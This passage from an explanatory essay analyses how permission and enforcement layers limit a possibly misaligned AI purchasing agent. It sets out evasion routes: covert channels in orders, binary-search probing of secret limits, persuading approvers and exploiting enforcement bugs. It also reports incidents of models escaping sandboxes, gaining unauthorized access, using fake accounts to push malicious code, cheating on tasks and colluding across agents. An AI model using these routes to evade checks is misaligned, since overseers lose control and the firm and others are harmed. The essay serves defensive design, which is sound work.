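| A4 | a service that carries out calls | a supplier's site that secretly sells its order records | a true contract, which this adversary can make false |
| A5 | the model itself | a purchasing agent that plans for its own ends | no assumption about the model |

A dishonest service breaks an assumption of the proof because its calls have effects that their contracts omit, but a model's malice alone doesn't break any assumption. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken steadily from A1 to A5.

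Some other designs don't go as far as A5. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) assumes that models are unreliable but not malicious. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes the model's reasoning among its trusted components. Wei and Xiong instead treat the agent as a "talented, corruptible employee" whose proposals always need checking.

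The guarantee holds only if no adversary controls the services that issue grants, hold credentials and record spending, the people who sign effect contracts, or the enforcement code. It also assumes that no adversary can break the cryptography or the device's security hardware. It doesn't cover harm from covert leaks by a compromised model, poor work on the task, or information that has already reached someone. A capable agent could cause all three kinds of harm, and it could also try to make the assumptions false.

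### The worst permitted outcome

A policy determines which outcomes are possible, but the agent's aims affect which of them occurs. Let t be one permitted way for the task to go, L(t) the resulting loss, and p(t) the chance that a mistaken agent ends up there. The two kinds of agent then cost:

agent that makes mistakes: Σ p(t) L(t), on average

agent that seeks the loss: max L(t), if it finds the worst case

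Suppose one in 10,000 permitted ways of restocking the office wastes the whole $500, and an agent mistakenly picks a permitted way at random on 1 task in 100. The firm then loses the full $500 once in a million tasks, which averages a twentieth of a cent per task. An agent that searches for a wasteful plan costs the firm $500 each time it finds and uses one. Its goal may only be to send business to a particular seller, not to make the firm lose money.

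The firm should therefore assume that every effect it permits will happen. Under the original grant, the worst case is that the agent wastes $500 and sends every supplier file it can read to both the order desk and the bookkeeper. Disclosing the files may cost the firm more than the wasted $500. If the firm buys ten boxes of toner a month at $34 each, and the supplier learns that it would pay $40 and raises the price to match, the firm pays an extra $720 a year.

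The worst case also grows as tasks repeat. A new $500 grant every week puts $26,000 a year at risk, unless one budget covers all the tasks. If 10,000 firms each grant $500 to the same model, and it has the same hidden goal at every firm, they could lose $5 million in total on one task each. Every firm's checks would pass, and no single firm's policy would limit the total.

Even so, knowing the worst case is useful. If the firm can accept losing the $500 and having the supplier read its files, it can use the agent without knowing anything about the agent's goals. This holds only if the worst case includes every effect the agent can cause.

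### Harm built from permitted steps

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists data theft that combines permission to read data with a tool that can send it. Each call passes its own check. If a grant permits twelve kinds of effect, there are 144 ordered pairs and 248,832 sequences of five, so no owner can review every sequence.

A single permitted step can also do harm. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. An agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent's job was to free up space, so a rule that simply allowed deletion would not have prevented this.

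Companies tolerate broad permissions for employees partly because employees have other restraints. Shajari points out that an employee may be allowed to do something and still hold back because it seems inappropriate, breaks a professional duty or could get them fired. An agent doesn't automatically have any of these restraints. If a firm copies an employee's permissions to an agent, it may be copying rules that were safe only when combined with the employee's judgment.

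The rule against sending outside mail after reading a confidential file covers every sequence that contains those two steps, so owners don't have to forbid each harmful sequence separately. Wei and Xiong also propose ranking effects by whether someone can reverse them. A standing grant could cover reads and changes that have a practical remedy, such as deleting a backed-up file. Disclosures, physical actions and most spending would need fresh approval from a person, and nobody could approve their own request. But paying and sending mail are most of the purchasing agent's job, so the manager would have to approve nearly every order.

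In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), rules that tied calls to approved destinations and intentions blocked 88.9 percent of the planted goals that would have had side effects on the AgentDojo benchmark, and kept 93.8 percent of user tasks intact. Across all the paper's tests, several kinds of attack, including data theft and tool abuse, still had some success under every configuration. The tests replayed recorded or artificial requests, so they don't show how much better a live agent would do by adapting.

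Rules are even less useful against deliberately poor work. An agent could choose the more expensive of two permitted suppliers or let the office run out of paper without breaking any rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses this as "diffuse sandbagging" (sandbagging is deliberate underperformance).

### Effects that no enforcement point sees

Owners can be wrong about what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first search for such cases missed a whole set of records from tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records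 and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

The configuration mistake would matter just as much if the models had a different motive, because a policy can't control a connection that its enforcement point doesn't cover. Anthropic considers the models' behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling them to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on, which is a reasonable point about their motives.

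The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests.

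If a route bypasses the enforcement point, the firm needs to isolate the agent from it, because more detailed rules would not close it. The firm could run the purchasing agent on a machine that has no browser or saved passwords and connects only to the firm's gateway. It should then test the machine for other connections instead of relying on the configuration file. The agent could no longer compare prices on the open web, so the firm would have to supply prices another way.

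### Information carried in permitted text

In 1973 Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. One of his examples was the program's bill. The owner has a legitimate reason to receive it, but the program can vary it to encode a customer's secrets. The purchasing agent could do the same with its orders.

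How much such a channel can carry depends on how many different messages the agent may send. A choice among N acceptable messages carries log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 16-digit card number takes about 54 bits. If a letter to the order desk allows 30 independent two-way choices, such as "please" or "kindly", two letters can carry the number.

The firm could replace letters with a form that offers 20 products in 5 pack sizes. That leaves 100 possible orders, so each order can encode two decimal digits and the card number takes eight orders. Each is also a real purchase, so an agent using orders as a code may buy things the office doesn't need. A 50-kilobyte price list would take about 60,000 orders. The form therefore prevents bulk leaks but not short ones, and the agent could send further information by choosing when to order.

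The recipient also has to know the code, so this threat is small when the agent has no accomplice. But an agent at the supplier that runs on the same model might work out the code without any prior arrangement.

Agents have already communicated in ways their owners did not intend. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The incident shows that isolation between agents can fail at a large scale. These agents were not hiding data in ordinary business letters, so whether agents would or could do that remains untested here.

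A filter that reads each letter would have to recognize a code it has never seen. Labels that stop the agent from sending outside mail after it reads confidential data are more reliable, but they also block honest negotiation. The surest protection is to keep the secret from the agent. If the firm's own software compares each quote with the top price and returns only "accept" or "reject", the agent never reads the number. Each answer still reveals something about the top price, so the software has to limit how many quotes the agent may submit.

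### Learning the rules from refusals

An agent can use refusals to find a secret payment limit. By halving the range each time, it could find a limit between one cent and $500 in at most 16 tries. This is expensive with real payments because every try below the limit goes through. If the payment tool has a preview function that only reports whether a payment would pass, the agent can search without spending anything. The firm should count refused previews along with refused payments.

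A limit on refusals also has to apply across tasks. If the firm suspends each task after five refusals, agents that share notes across 20 tasks can still collect 100 refusals. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident joined experiments that risked failing their own task in order to produce information for the other agents. A penalty that falls on only one agent would not deter agents that behave this way.

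Little research addresses this failure directly. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* leaves how agents respond to denials to future work. The OpenHands agents that turned to staging after a refusal were following their instructions. AISI warns that sandboxed agents may gather information about their test environment, which is a related ability.

The safest assumption is that the agent knows every rule. The $500 budget and the list of two addresses work just as well against an agent that has read them. A rule that flags orders above a secret amount stops working once the agent learns the amount, and a classifier stops working once the agent finds its blind spots. The firm can still use these checks to catch careless agents, but it shouldn't count on them when it calculates the worst case.

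### Persuading the person who approves

Human approval adds judgment that a fixed rule lacks, but it also gives the agent someone to persuade. During AISI's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the behavior as severe overreach and dishonesty. The developer was a stranger with no responsibility for supervising the model. An office manager who has worked with an agent for months might be more trusting, even before approval fatigue sets in.

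Persistence makes this worse. Suppose a misleading request has a 10 percent chance of getting the manager's approval. If the agent can ask 20 times with a new explanation each time, and the chances are independent, at least one request succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Requiring approval from two people who decide independently lowers this to about 18 percent. But their decisions are not really independent if both rely on the same misleading explanation.

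A better policy helps considerably with this failure. After a refusal, it can block further requests for the same effect. It can also require the approval screen to take the supplier, the amount and the change in the budget from the firm's records instead of the agent's message, so the agent can't misstate them. The agent can still invent a reason for the purchase, which the manager can only check by investigating.

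### Flaws in the enforcing software

Every guarantee so far depends on the enforcement code working, and AI models have become very good at finding flaws in code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published software flaws. Published flaws may be easier to find than new ones, since the model could have been trained on descriptions of them. But Mythos 5.2 also roughly doubled its predecessor's results when searching for flaws in Firefox, even though the browser's makers had already been checking it with earlier Claude models all year.

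Enforcement software for agents is much newer than Firefox and has probably had far less scrutiny. An external partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before they deploy the software. If the enforcement point is small, they can also examine all of it and perhaps prove parts of it correct. An agent needs only one remaining flaw, but the firm can make that flaw harder to reach by running the enforcement point on a separate machine. Separate checks by the card issuer and the mail server would also limit what the agent gains from a flaw in the gateway. Rewriting the policy doesn't help, because the faulty software may not apply it.

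### Whether agents use the gaps they find

The failures above describe what an agent could do, but how often current agents do such things varies greatly between models.

In Anthropic's controlled tests, Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from sandboxes than earlier models, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that places something useful just outside a weak sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

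Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced how often the models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent. With that reduction, a model that reached outside in a third of cases would still do so in about 1.3 percent. But a clear description of the rules helps mainly when the agent is willing to follow them. It could give an agent with its own goal useful information about the sandbox.

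Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. In the December 2026 results, which covered 25 scenarios and 20 models, agents cheated in anywhere from 0.8 percent of runs (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8 percent (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). If the firm's weekly tasks were as tempting as these scenarios, even the best model would have about a one in three chance of cheating at least once in a year.

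Cheating on a test is different from pursuing a hidden goal, but an agent determined to finish its assigned job may look for the same gaps in a control layer as an agent with a goal of its own. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found violations in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, and in those the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to serve an independent goal. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goal, and that internal signs suggested it knew it was crossing a line.

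Low rates in tests are also hard to interpret if a model suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in its models is low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so the argument depends partly on what the models can't do. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review, though METR states that the conclusions did not change before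 publication.

Protection that depends on an agent's limited capability weakens as models get stronger. The *Risk Report* lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. A more capable agent still can't get the 501st dollar past a sound ledger, but the manager, the secret thresholds and any hidden flaws in the software become easier targets.

### What a better policy can repair

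The remedies differ because some of these failures come from rules the owner could have written and others occur where no rule applies:

| Failure | What a better policy can do | What else the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from permitted steps | forbid the combinations that the owner can describe | training for the ones nobody described, and a smaller grant to limit the damage |
| Effects outside enforcement | nothing, until an enforcement point covers the route | isolation |
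| Information in permitted text | restrict the form and number of messages | a smaller grant that leaves out the secret |
| Learning from refusals | use rules that still work when the agent knows them, and count refusals across tasks | a smaller grant, so that the limits are safe even if the agent finds them |
| Persuading the approver | show facts from trusted records and block repeated requests | training for honesty, and an approver with time to investigate |
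| Flaws in enforcing software | nothing, if the flaw lets the agent avoid the policy | isolation, small and well-tested code, and prompt repairs |

Only a smaller grant reduces the loss without requiring the firm to predict how the agent will misbehave. Suppose the firm cuts the budget to $200, gives the agent one price list with no confidential prices, and makes it order through the form. In the worst case, the firm then loses $200 and that list instead of $500 and every supplier file. The agent can no longer negotiate or choose among suppliers, so a person has to do both.

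The firm could look for authority to remove by measuring the share of granted effects that the agent uses, as Wei and Xiong propose. If the agent may read 60 supplier files and opens only 6 in a typical task, the share is 0.1, and most of the other 54 files probably don't belong in the grant. An agent that wanted to keep its access could open all 60, so the firm should also compare the grant with the smallest set of effects the task requires. Wei and Xiong include a measure for that too, but they have not yet validated either measure at scale.

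Training has to cover what an agent does within its grant. Shajari notes that writing a requirement into a policy doesn't guarantee it if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it, and "buy what is best for the firm" is such a requirement. Wei and Xiong concede at the end of their paper that authorization limits what an agent can do but doesn't make its behavior competent or benign, and they leave that to alignment. That position is more defensible than their slogan about the control plane. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly treats permission frameworks as one of four areas of work on agents, because no single solution is likely to cover every risk.

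Some jobs can't be done with a grant of access small enough to be safe. A firm can tolerate an untrustworthy purchasing agent that has $200 and a price list. But an agent that maintains the firm's payment system or its enforcement software needs access that could defeat the other limits, so it may be able to do more harm than the firm can tolerate. The firm then depends on sound training and on independent review of every change the agent makes before it takes effect.
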